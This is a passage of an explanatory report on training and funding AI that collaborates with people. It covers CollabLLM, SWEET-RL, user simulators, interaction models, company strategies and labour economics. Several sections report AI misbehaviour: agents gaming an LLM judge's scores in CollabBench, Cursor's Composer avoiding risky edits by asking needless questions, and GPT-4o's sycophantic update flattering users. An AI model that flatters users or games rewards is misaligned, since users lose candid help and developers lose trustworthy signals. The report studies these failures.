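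Another objection is that this is ordinary human-computer interaction research, a field with tested methods for measuring trust, mental effort and shared understanding. On this view, machine-learning researchers should borrow those methods or leave the work to specialists. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the methods rely on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who describe their thoughts aloud, which would be impractical for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Developers who want to train on such measures also need signals that a computer can extract from a record of the conversation.

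Those signals need checking against the slower methods. For example, a user who often overrides the AI might distrust it without good reason or might be catching its mistakes, and a count of overrides cannot show which. The objection is right that much of the necessary expertise lies in the older field, but that is not a reason for AI developers to go without the measurements.

### When a high score does not mean good teamwork

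Satisfaction scores are simple to collect, but a model could easily raise them by flattering users or hiding its uncertainty. Users can also be wrong about how much a model helped, as the programmers in METR's first trial were.

*CollabBench* shows how hard this is to avoid. It rewards agents for communicating, which on its own would encourage pointless messages, so a language model also judges how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic each step is. But an agent can learn to raise the judge's scores instead of helping its partner. The researchers found that even after extensive training, the agents' communication and empathy with real people remained imperfect, and they call for rewards that are harder to game.

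Kulveit and colleagues recommend combining validated questionnaires with objective results. A model that pleased users but made their work worse would then score badly on the objective results. Researchers could also ask independent judges who don't know which model helped to assess the work.

Leaving satisfaction out creates a different problem. When CollabBench trained an agent only for efficiency, the agent finished tasks faster but gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. In the study with 15 people, this agent and the fully trained one both needed significantly fewer steps than the original model, but participants rated the efficiency-only agent much lower and described it as cold. It would have scored well on a test that measured only the team's result, even though it had largely stopped collaborating.

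## How can models be trained to work with people?

Developers can train a language model to be a better partner by scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. In experiments, people have preferred working with models trained this way. There is much less evidence that the work itself improved, because the tests with real users mostly measured their opinions of the model or of what they had written with it.

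### Why a full answer beats a good question

The householder with the burst pipe uploads some photographs and asks for an insurance claim. One model immediately writes a neatly formatted claim but leaves out the rug, because it assumes the rug was in the cellar, which the policy excludes. The householder has to explain that the rug was upstairs that week, then read a second version. Another model first asks where the rug was when the pipe burst. The householder answers that it was upstairs and gets a correct claim the first time.

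The question leads to the better conversation, but a common training method would favour the full claim. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that this mostly rewards each reply by itself. To a rater comparing the two opening replies, the finished claim looks more helpful than the question because nobody has noticed the missing rug yet. A developer could tell raters to value good questions, but the raters would have to guess which questions would help later.

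Training on automatically checked answers usually involves no user, so a model gains nothing by asking questions. Adding a user is not enough. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models manage people's emotions, explains that a single score at the end of a conversation does not show which replies helped. If a task takes six replies and the result is right, training may strengthen all six, including a useless one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

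### Scoring the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues estimate the value of a reply from the conversations it leads to. Their method, CollabLLM, has four steps:

1. The model proposes several replies to the conversation so far.
2. A user simulator continues the conversation from each reply for a few turns. The simulator is another language model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to play a user who has a particular goal.
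3. A scoring function rates each of the resulting conversations.
4. Each reply receives the average score of the conversations that followed it, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The paper calls this average the multiturn-aware reward, or MR:

MR(m) = E[R\*(h + m + f)]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is a simulated continuation, and E means the average over continuations. The score of a whole conversation, R\*, has three parts:

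R\* ≈ S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures how well the final result matches a reference solution. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and the token count is a proxy for the user's effort in reading and typing. The constant λ sets the penalty for each token, and the total penalty is capped at 1. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

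Invented scores for the insurance claim show how this changes the ranking. With λ = 0.0002, every 1,000 tokens cost 0.2.

| Opening reply | Simulated continuation | S | Length penalty | J | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full claim | Householder spots the missing rug and asks for a new version | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Full claim | Householder submits the claim without the rug | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
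| Question | Householder answers at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Question | Householder is unsure and has to check | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The full claim averages 0.8 and the question averages 1.25, so training would favour the question. If the householder had already said where the rug was, asking would add length without improving the result, and the full claim could score higher.

In a similar example from the CollabLLM paper, a simulated user wanted a short program to split a text file into words. An ordinary model also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for, and its program was still wrong after the user objected. The CollabLLM model first asked about the user's preferences, then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge of helpfulness preferred the ordinary model's opening reply, but the multiturn-aware reward scored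 the CollabLLM model's questions much higher.

Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task. They compared it with the original model and with a version that had only received an instruction to ask questions and follow up. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user throughout.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
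| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity rating (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports that task performance was on average 18.5 per cent better, in relative terms, than with the best alternative. The absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. The interactivity rating rose much more, as expected, because the training reward included a similar rating. The conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the model wrote about 2,370 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,400 before training.

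In a user study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three versions. Compared with the ordinary model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. It cut time by 15.6 per cent compared with the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. The writers rated the quality of their own documents, at an average of 8.5 out of 10 with CollabLLM, but no independent judge read them, so the study does not show that CollabLLM improved the writing.

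CollabLLM may also have learned to ask too often. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how harmful a wrong guess is compared with an unnecessary question.

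The number of clarifying questions a model asks is a poor measure of collaboration, because a model can learn to ask them to avoid work. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model partly on the edits the model makes to users' code. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

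### Finding the reply that helped

CollabLLM has to simulate several conversations to score one reply. SWEET-RL, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced with their ColBench test, learns from finished conversations instead. It trains a critic, a second model that judges each reply. Unlike the model in training, which is given only the conversation, the critic is also given the reference solution, such as the finished program on which the simulated user's answers are based. The critic can therefore judge a question by what the answer will reveal.

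The critic estimates the advantage of a reply, which is how much the reply improves the expected result:

A(o, a, c) = Q(o, a, c) − V(o, c)

Here o is the conversation so far, a is the reply and c is the hidden solution. V is the expected final score before the model chooses a reply, and Q is the expected final score after it chooses reply a. If the model would normally succeed in 40 per cent of conversations from this point, but 60 per cent after asking how the program should treat an empty file, that question has an advantage of 0.2.

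Nobody labels the individual replies. Zhou and colleagues give the critic pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a better result, and train it to minimise:

−log σ(β ΣA(better conversation) − β ΣA(worse conversation))

Each sum covers all the model's replies in a conversation, β is a constant, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The critic reduces this loss by giving the replies in the better conversation a higher total. One pair gives little information about any particular reply, but over thousands of pairs, the kinds of reply that tend to appear in successful conversations should get higher scores.

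The critic then guides the model's training. At each point in a stored conversation, the model generates 16 replies and the critic ranks them. Training takes one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half, and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-ranked one. This stage requires no responses from real or simulated users.

SWEET-RL raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ColBench's programming tasks from 22.4 to 40.4 per cent. A simpler method, which compared whole conversations without judging individual replies, reached 34.4 per cent. When SWEET-RL's critic could not see the reference solution, the success rate fell to 31.2 per cent, so most of the method's advantage seems to come from showing the critic that solution. SWEET-RL also needs plenty of data, and with only 3,000 stored conversations it did worse than the simpler method.

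SWEET-RL relies on a reference solution, so it is limited to tasks where the goal already exists in full and the model only has to get it from the user. CollabLLM's S term has the same limitation.

### Practising with more realistic users

CollabLLM trains with a simulated user, which may not behave like a real one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small model in the same way and varied only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, so that it learned to write as they do.

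Language models scored each whole conversation during training. Afterwards, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the reply they preferred at each turn.

| The assistant's training | Score with the role-playing simulator (0–100) | Score with an unfamiliar simulator based on real messages (0–100) | Comparisons won against the original, with real people |
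|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Against the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Against the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but real people liked it no better than the original. Its score also rose 12 points with a simulator it hadn't trained with, so even a large improvement with an unfamiliar simulator may not carry over to people. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won more often, but its 58 per cent win rate is only a modest lead, since 50 per cent would be a tie.

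Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using a larger language model to simulate the user when training assistants. A larger simulator did produce better assistants when it was trained on real messages. The researchers suggest that a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

These results do not refute CollabLLM, which improved people's ratings using a role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues used a smaller model, scored each conversation as a whole rather than each reply, and did not measure how long people took. CollabLLM's look-ahead might also have made better use of an unrealistic simulator. Testing that would require training CollabLLM with each kind of simulator and having people try both resulting models.

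Other methods are designed to get more information from each turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) rewards each exchange based on the simulated user's next reaction, and adds a reward for the final result. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulator's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on single replies, which the model sees only during training. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant learns to revise its reply by anticipating the user's response, and loses reward for extra turns and long messages. User reactions are available at every turn, even without a reference solution. But a user may react well to a reply that makes the result worse, so the value of these reactions depends on measuring the result separately.

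### Models that listen while they talk

In all these methods, the model and the user still take turns. A typical chatbot receives nothing until the user sends a message, and takes in nothing new while it replies. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this excludes people from work that still needs them, because the interface gives them no way to take part. In May 2026, it previewed an alternative called an "interaction model", which takes in sound, video and text continuously and can speak at the same time.

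The model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into 200-millisecond slices and alternates between processing one slice of input and generating one slice of output, which may be silence. The model itself has to judge whether a pause means that the person is thinking or waiting for an answer, whereas most commercial voice systems use a separate, simpler program to guess when someone has finished speaking. It can also interrupt, translate while someone is still talking, or speak up when something appears on camera. A householder could walk through the house with a phone, and the model could ask about the rug as soon as it came into view.

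Such short slices leave little time for reasoning, so the system includes a second model that works in the background. When a request needs more thought, the interaction model sends the full conversation to the background model, which reasons, searches the web or uses other software. Meanwhile, the interaction model keeps talking with the user and brings in results as they arrive. On a test of reasoning about spoken questions, the interaction model scored 75.7 per cent alone and 96.5 per cent with the background model.

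Thinking Machines Lab compared the system with voice models from OpenAI and Google, at different settings for how much they reason before speaking:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | Gemini-3.1-flash-live, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.94 |
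| Handling interruptions and other speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 36.1% |
| Answering spoken questions about video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 90.0% |

Thinking Machines Lab's new model replied fastest and handled interruptions much better than its three rivals. But OpenAI's model at its highest setting followed instructions better, and all three rivals answered more questions about video correctly. These results partly reflect a trade-off between speed and capability. The lab had already trained larger models, which it expected to interact better, but they were too slow to use in real time.

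The result on interruptions is impressive but narrow. FD-bench v1.5 tests how a model responds to recorded speech in which someone interrupts, says "uh-huh" or talks to another person, or in which there are voices in the background. A recording cannot react to the model, so the test does not show whether a person and the model would understand each other. The company also built its own tests, such as counting exercise repetitions aloud from a video, on which rival models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. Those tests show new abilities, but they do not involve a person and the model producing something together either.

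It is therefore unknown whether people work better with an interaction model. To test this, researchers could have two groups use the same background model, one through the interaction model and the other through ordinary chat, and compare the finished work. Quick interruptions might help someone repairing a boiler but distract someone writing a difficult paragraph. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the 200-millisecond design, since the company has not disclosed its training data or methods, according to *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026).

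### Approval is not performance

The simplest way to involve real people in training is to reward the model for replies they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed how this can go wrong. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

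OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well.

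OpenAI said in an earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Preferring the full insurance claim to the question about the rug is the same mistake, because in both cases people approve before they know how things will turn out. Scoring the whole conversation helps only if the score includes the result, because a user may be just as pleased with a flattering conversation at the end as after the first reply.

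More recent research suggests that the problem persists. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In one test, the model answered questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong or different answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. Without pressure, all four were about equally accurate on a test of general knowledge, so they differed in how readily they gave way to the user.

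Two hundred people then each discussed political and social questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would push it away from standing by its correct answers. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that more flattery brings little extra approval once a model is agreeable.

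In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Another language model graded the final emails, and the grades did not differ significantly between versions. People's approval therefore did not match the quality of the work, though the emails may have been too easy a task to reveal a difference.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed, and a developer could fix that without making the model less accurate. The researchers also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that anyone knowingly chose a wrong answer. Some people also dislike constant agreement. One participant in the CollabLLM study complained that the ordinary model "just agreed with me on pretty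 much everything".

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, even though such replies could harm their judgment. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for beginners to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. This is direct evidence that sycophancy can damage joint work, because a partner who gives way when challenged cannot correct the other's mistakes.

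Better reasoning alone may not make models candid with users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge accounts of personal conflicts and then to reply to the person involved. Models that had judged the person to be in the wrong often left this out of the reply, so the failure lay in how they dealt with the user.

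OpenAI responded to its failure by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good. A developer could also base some of the reward on what happens later, such as whether the insurer paid the claim or the code still worked a month afterwards. Such results are harder to influence with flattery, but they arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the conversation.

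The CollabLLM formula offers some protection, because its S term rewards a correct result whether or not the user enjoyed the conversation. But S requires a reference solution, and training with realistic users seems to help most on tasks that have none. In an automated test by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator led the other by the most in creative writing, and had no significant lead in mathematics or coding. In open-ended work, developers have to rely more on judgments of quality, and the easiest judgment to collect is the user's approval.

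## What do AI companies and funders say they want, and what do they pay for?

OpenAI, Microsoft and several newer companies say they want AI that works with people, but much of their visible effort goes into AI that needs less human help. Two start-ups have raised large sums to build collaborative AI, and the larger one also spends heavily on general capability. Companies generally don't publish how they divide researchers and computing power between the two aims, so outsiders must judge from the companies' goals, products and any internal figures they release.

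### OpenAI's automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. An "intern-level" research assistant was to come first, by September 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap leading to a "fully autonomous" system that could run research projects independently. OpenAI also planned $1.4 trillion of computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

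In OpenAI's plan of June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 a significant fraction of the company's research might be "done by AI systems in tandem with our own researchers". They added, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy.

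The new wording gave people a larger role, but OpenAI was still working towards an automated AI researcher. This was the first of the three goals in the June plan, although Altman and Pachocki now wanted the researcher to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built its research intern and was making strong progress towards the automated researcher, and that the target was still March 2028. The two descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI could build a system capable of running a project alone and then have it work alongside staff. "Tandem" therefore leaves unclear how much the staff would contribute.

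The September figures give a better idea of what OpenAI is paying for. By mid-August, its research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. More researchers were running four or more agents at once, which leaves less time to work closely with any of them.

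In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, although setting priorities takes few words whoever does it. OpenAI treats the interventions as a sign that agents still need steering. A company that put collaboration first would also want to know whether the interventions made the research better than an agent could have made it alone, which the published figures don't show.

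The agents have replaced some collaboration between people. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This may have usefully saved people time, since the agents were good at such problems.

In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company reported that over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. One week is a short period, but this suggests that slowing one line of capability research won't by itself free resources for collaboration, because other training can absorb them.

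### Anthropic's measure of who leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who was leading.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, while Anthropic estimates who leads a project, so nobody can use the two figures to rank the companies. Neither figure measures teamwork. Anthropic's figure rises when Claude takes over leading a project, whether or not the researchers' contribution would have improved the result. Its rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is strong evidence of growing autonomy inside the company, but keeping people involved could have either helped or hurt the results.

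Anthropic's customers appear to divide the work in a more traditional way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Expertise still mattered, because Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The sessions ended four months before the August estimate, so customers may since have moved in the same direction as Anthropic's researchers.

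### Two companies founded on collaboration

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which developed the interaction model that can listen while it talks. In its founding statement, the company promised to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems", which doesn't rule out building autonomous systems too. In the same statement, it called model intelligence the "cornerstone" and committed to building models at the frontier of capability in fields such as science and programming.

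Its releases reflect both commitments. The interaction model, previewed in May 2026, differs clearly from what most laboratories build. Inkling, which followed in July, is a much more conventional general-purpose model. It has 975 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) compares the model with four rivals on ten benchmarks and shows it building a web application from a single prompt. In another demonstration, the model learns to avoid the letter "e" by writing training data and fine-tuning itself on it.

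Unlike the leading closed models, Inkling is available for anyone to download and modify. The company acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available and presents it as a good base for customisation. The company's main source of revenue is Tinker, a service that lets customers train models on their own data. This gives customers more control over AI, but customisation is different from collaboration, since a law firm could use Tinker to train a model to draft contracts either with its lawyers or without them.

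Investors have put a lot of money into this mixture. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, at a $12 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In March 2026, the company announced an investment of undisclosed size from the chipmaker Nvidia and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, partly to train frontier models (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). By September it was in talks to raise more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) gave an updated amount of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, but nobody had signed a deal.

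Nvidia's involvement is weak evidence of demand for collaborative AI. Jobs on Tinker run on Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia benefits whatever kind of model customers train.

Humans& is younger and has a narrower aim. Former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google founded it in late 2025, and it raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to The New York Times, as cited in Bowden (2026), *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*. Goodwin, the law firm that advised on the deal, puts the amount raised at over $500 million.

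The company's plans address some of the weaknesses of ordinary training. It intends to train models to ask users questions and remember the answers, and to build software that helps people collaborate with one another and with AI. When it raised the money, it was three months old, and both the models and the software were still plans. The funding shows that investors would pay for the idea, but not that the training works or that customers want the product.

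These companies' spending therefore differs only partly from that of other laboratories. Thinking Machines Lab has built something that a company interested only in unattended agents would have had little reason to build. But like its rivals, it also buys computing power for frontier training and promotes its models with standalone tests. This strategy is reasonable if a good partner has to be capable, although it makes the company a poor test of whether collaboration can attract funding by itself.

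### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, proposed a third approach. He announced a team to build AI that far exceeds human performance but stays within limits. The systems would mostly specialise in one field, such as medicine or clean energy, and would have "real restrictions on autonomy". Suleyman wants them to support human roles rather than take them away.

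The announcement's main example compares AI with people. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and ordered more expensive tests. Suleyman expects doctors to welcome the help, but the comparison covers only A and H, in the notation used earlier, and not T.

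The limits on autonomy would not guarantee collaboration either, since a doctor could sign off whatever the system produced. The proposal is mainly about keeping powerful AI under control. Suleyman concedes that competition makes this difficult, because less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls for coordination between companies and governments.

### Public and charitable money

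The US government has listed collaboration as a research priority since 2016. Its first National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan made "effective methods for human-AI collaboration" the second of seven strategies, and the 2019 and 2023 updates kept it second. The plan guides federal agencies but does not set their budgets. The Trump administration invited comments on a new plan in April 2025, and its AI Action Plan called for one that July, so the 2023 list may not reflect current priorities.

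The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US university research, has given several institutes in this area about $20 million each over five years. One, based at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2020, studies AI that joins small groups of pupils as they work in class. Another, led by Georgia Tech since 2021, develops AI assistants for older people with cognitive decline and their caregivers. In 2025 the foundation added an institute at Brown University that studies how AI assistants should interact with people, beginning with mental health. These projects start with a group of people and study what AI could add, which is close to Engelbart's approach.

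DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding work on human-AI teams before most companies sold chatbots. Its ASIST programme, which began in 2019, developed agents designed to infer what the members of a team know and intend. Researchers tested them with people on simulated search-and-rescue missions in the video game *Minecraft*. A later programme, Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams, uses simulated people to study how such teams might perform. This is cheaper than recruiting soldiers for every test, but simulated people may not behave like real ones.

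Charitable funding is smaller and often has a different focus. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a commitment of $15 million, supports research on making advanced AI better at cooperating. Only part of its funding goes to human-AI collaboration, because much of the work it supports is about how AI agents behave towards one another, such as whether they can negotiate without conflict or might collude.

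### How the sums compare

Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists the largest technology companies' planned capital spending for the year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together that is up to about $740 billion.

| Funding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
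| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | Initial commitment |
| One National Science Foundation institute | about $20 million | Over five years |
| Humans&, first round | $480 million to over $500 million | Raised |
| Thinking Machines Lab, first round | $2 billion | Raised |
| Thinking Machines Lab, later round | $5 billion to $6 billion | In talks, September 2026 |
| Four technology companies' capital spending | up to about $740 billion | Planned for 2026 |

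The two start-ups' rounds, including the one still under discussion, total at most about $8.5 billion, just over 1 per cent of the four companies' capital spending for a single year. Companies dedicated to collaboration are therefore small relative to the industry whose direction they hope to change, but the percentage is not collaboration's share of AI research funding. Capital spending covers far more than research, including data centres that serve customers, many of whom use AI collaboratively, and, at Amazon, warehouses. Much of Thinking Machines Lab's money, meanwhile, will pay for general-purpose models.

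Public funding is smaller still. Humans& raised enough in one funding round to pay for 24 of the National Science Foundation's institutes. But public money can support work that is unlikely to make a profit, such as long studies of what pupils learn.

A comparison between start-ups is less discouraging. Cognition, which makes the autonomous coding agent Devin, raised more than $3 billion in December 2026 at a valuation of $78 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*). Its annualized revenue was over $1.4 billion, so the valuation was up to 56 times revenue. The Next Web estimates that the proposed price for Thinking Machines Lab was between 80 and 400 times revenue. Investors were evidently willing to consider a high price for a company that talks about collaboration. However, they may have been paying for its researchers or for Inkling's successors rather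 than for collaboration, and Cognition had far higher sales.

Established companies also pay to help people use AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has set up a subsidiary, DeployCo, that sends engineers into other businesses to fit AI into their work. This could make teams more effective or help a business automate more jobs, so even detailed records of OpenAI's spending might not show which aim the money served.

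### What workers asked for

Yijia Shao, who led the Collaborative Gym research, also led *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of whether AI developers are working on what workers want. Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers rated how much they would like AI to do each task, after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. They also chose how involved they wanted to be, on a five-level scale from no involvement to being essential throughout. Separately, 52 AI experts judged what AI could do.

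Workers were positive about automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. But in 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary.

Shao, Zope and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with the experts' judgments to sort the tasks into four groups:

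| | AI is capable of the task | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers do not want it automated | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

They then matched the tasks to companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, and 41 per cent of the company-task matches fell in the bottom row. Many of the start-ups were working on software development and business analysis. Wang and colleagues later found that agent benchmarks similarly concentrate on computing.

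The 41 per cent may look worse than it is. Workers were not positive about some 54 per cent of the tasks, so start-ups that chose tasks at random would probably have ended up in the bottom row at least as often. Matching a product to a task also doesn't show whether the product does the task alone or helps someone do it, so a start-up in the "red light" group might be building the partner that workers wanted. The experts gave their judgments in early 2025, and AI can now do many more of the tasks.

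The survey is better evidence about what workers want than about the start-ups. It found substantial demand for both automation and partnership, often from the same people for different parts of their jobs. But people may want to stay involved in tasks that AI would do better alone, and employers, who choose and pay for the software most employees use at work, may want something else.

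## Do market incentives favour replacing people over helping them?

Market incentives probably favour replacing people somewhat more than is good for society, at least in the United States, where wages are taxed much more heavily than software and equipment. An employer that replaces a worker also saves the wages, while the worker's family and town suffer much of the harm. Economists disagree about how strong the bias is and what to do about it, partly because a technology that replaces one worker can open a job to another.

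### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI designed to imitate people reduces their bargaining power as well as their wages. Suppose an insurer depends on experienced claims handlers who know which exclusions will stand up in court. It can't settle difficult claims without them, so they can ask for good pay and a say in how the company works. If the insurer then trains an AI on their past decisions, the handlers still know as much as before, but the company owns a copy of that knowledge and can manage without them.

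If AI replaces workers throughout an economy, more of the income goes to the technology's owners, and Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow. A government could still tax the owners and share out the wealth. But people living on those payments would have little power to stop the owners from cutting the payments, since nobody would need their work. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who have lost their power have no means of getting it back.

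AI that helps people do new things doesn't necessarily have this effect, because employers still need those people. An employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Brynjolfsson also argues that new products create more value than cheaper versions of old ones. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work they did, they would have had plenty of clay pots and free time, but no modern medicine.

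Brynjolfsson suggests several reasons why companies pursue augmentation too little despite its value. Researchers like to copy what humans can do because they know it is possible and useful. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task and measure the saving than to redesign a business. Many investors prefer companies that can grow without hiring. Governments add to the problem by taxing labour more heavily than equipment.

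The link between imitation and replacement is the weakest part of the argument. A calculator can replace a human clerk even though it works nothing like one, and an AI that imitates an expert can advise a beginner. Workers' bargaining power depends on whether the employer still needs them, which the AI's design only partly determines.

### Five kinds of technological change

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker AI as AI that raises the value of human expertise by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds to see which ones fit this definition, though most real technologies combine several.

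| Kind | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Falls | No |
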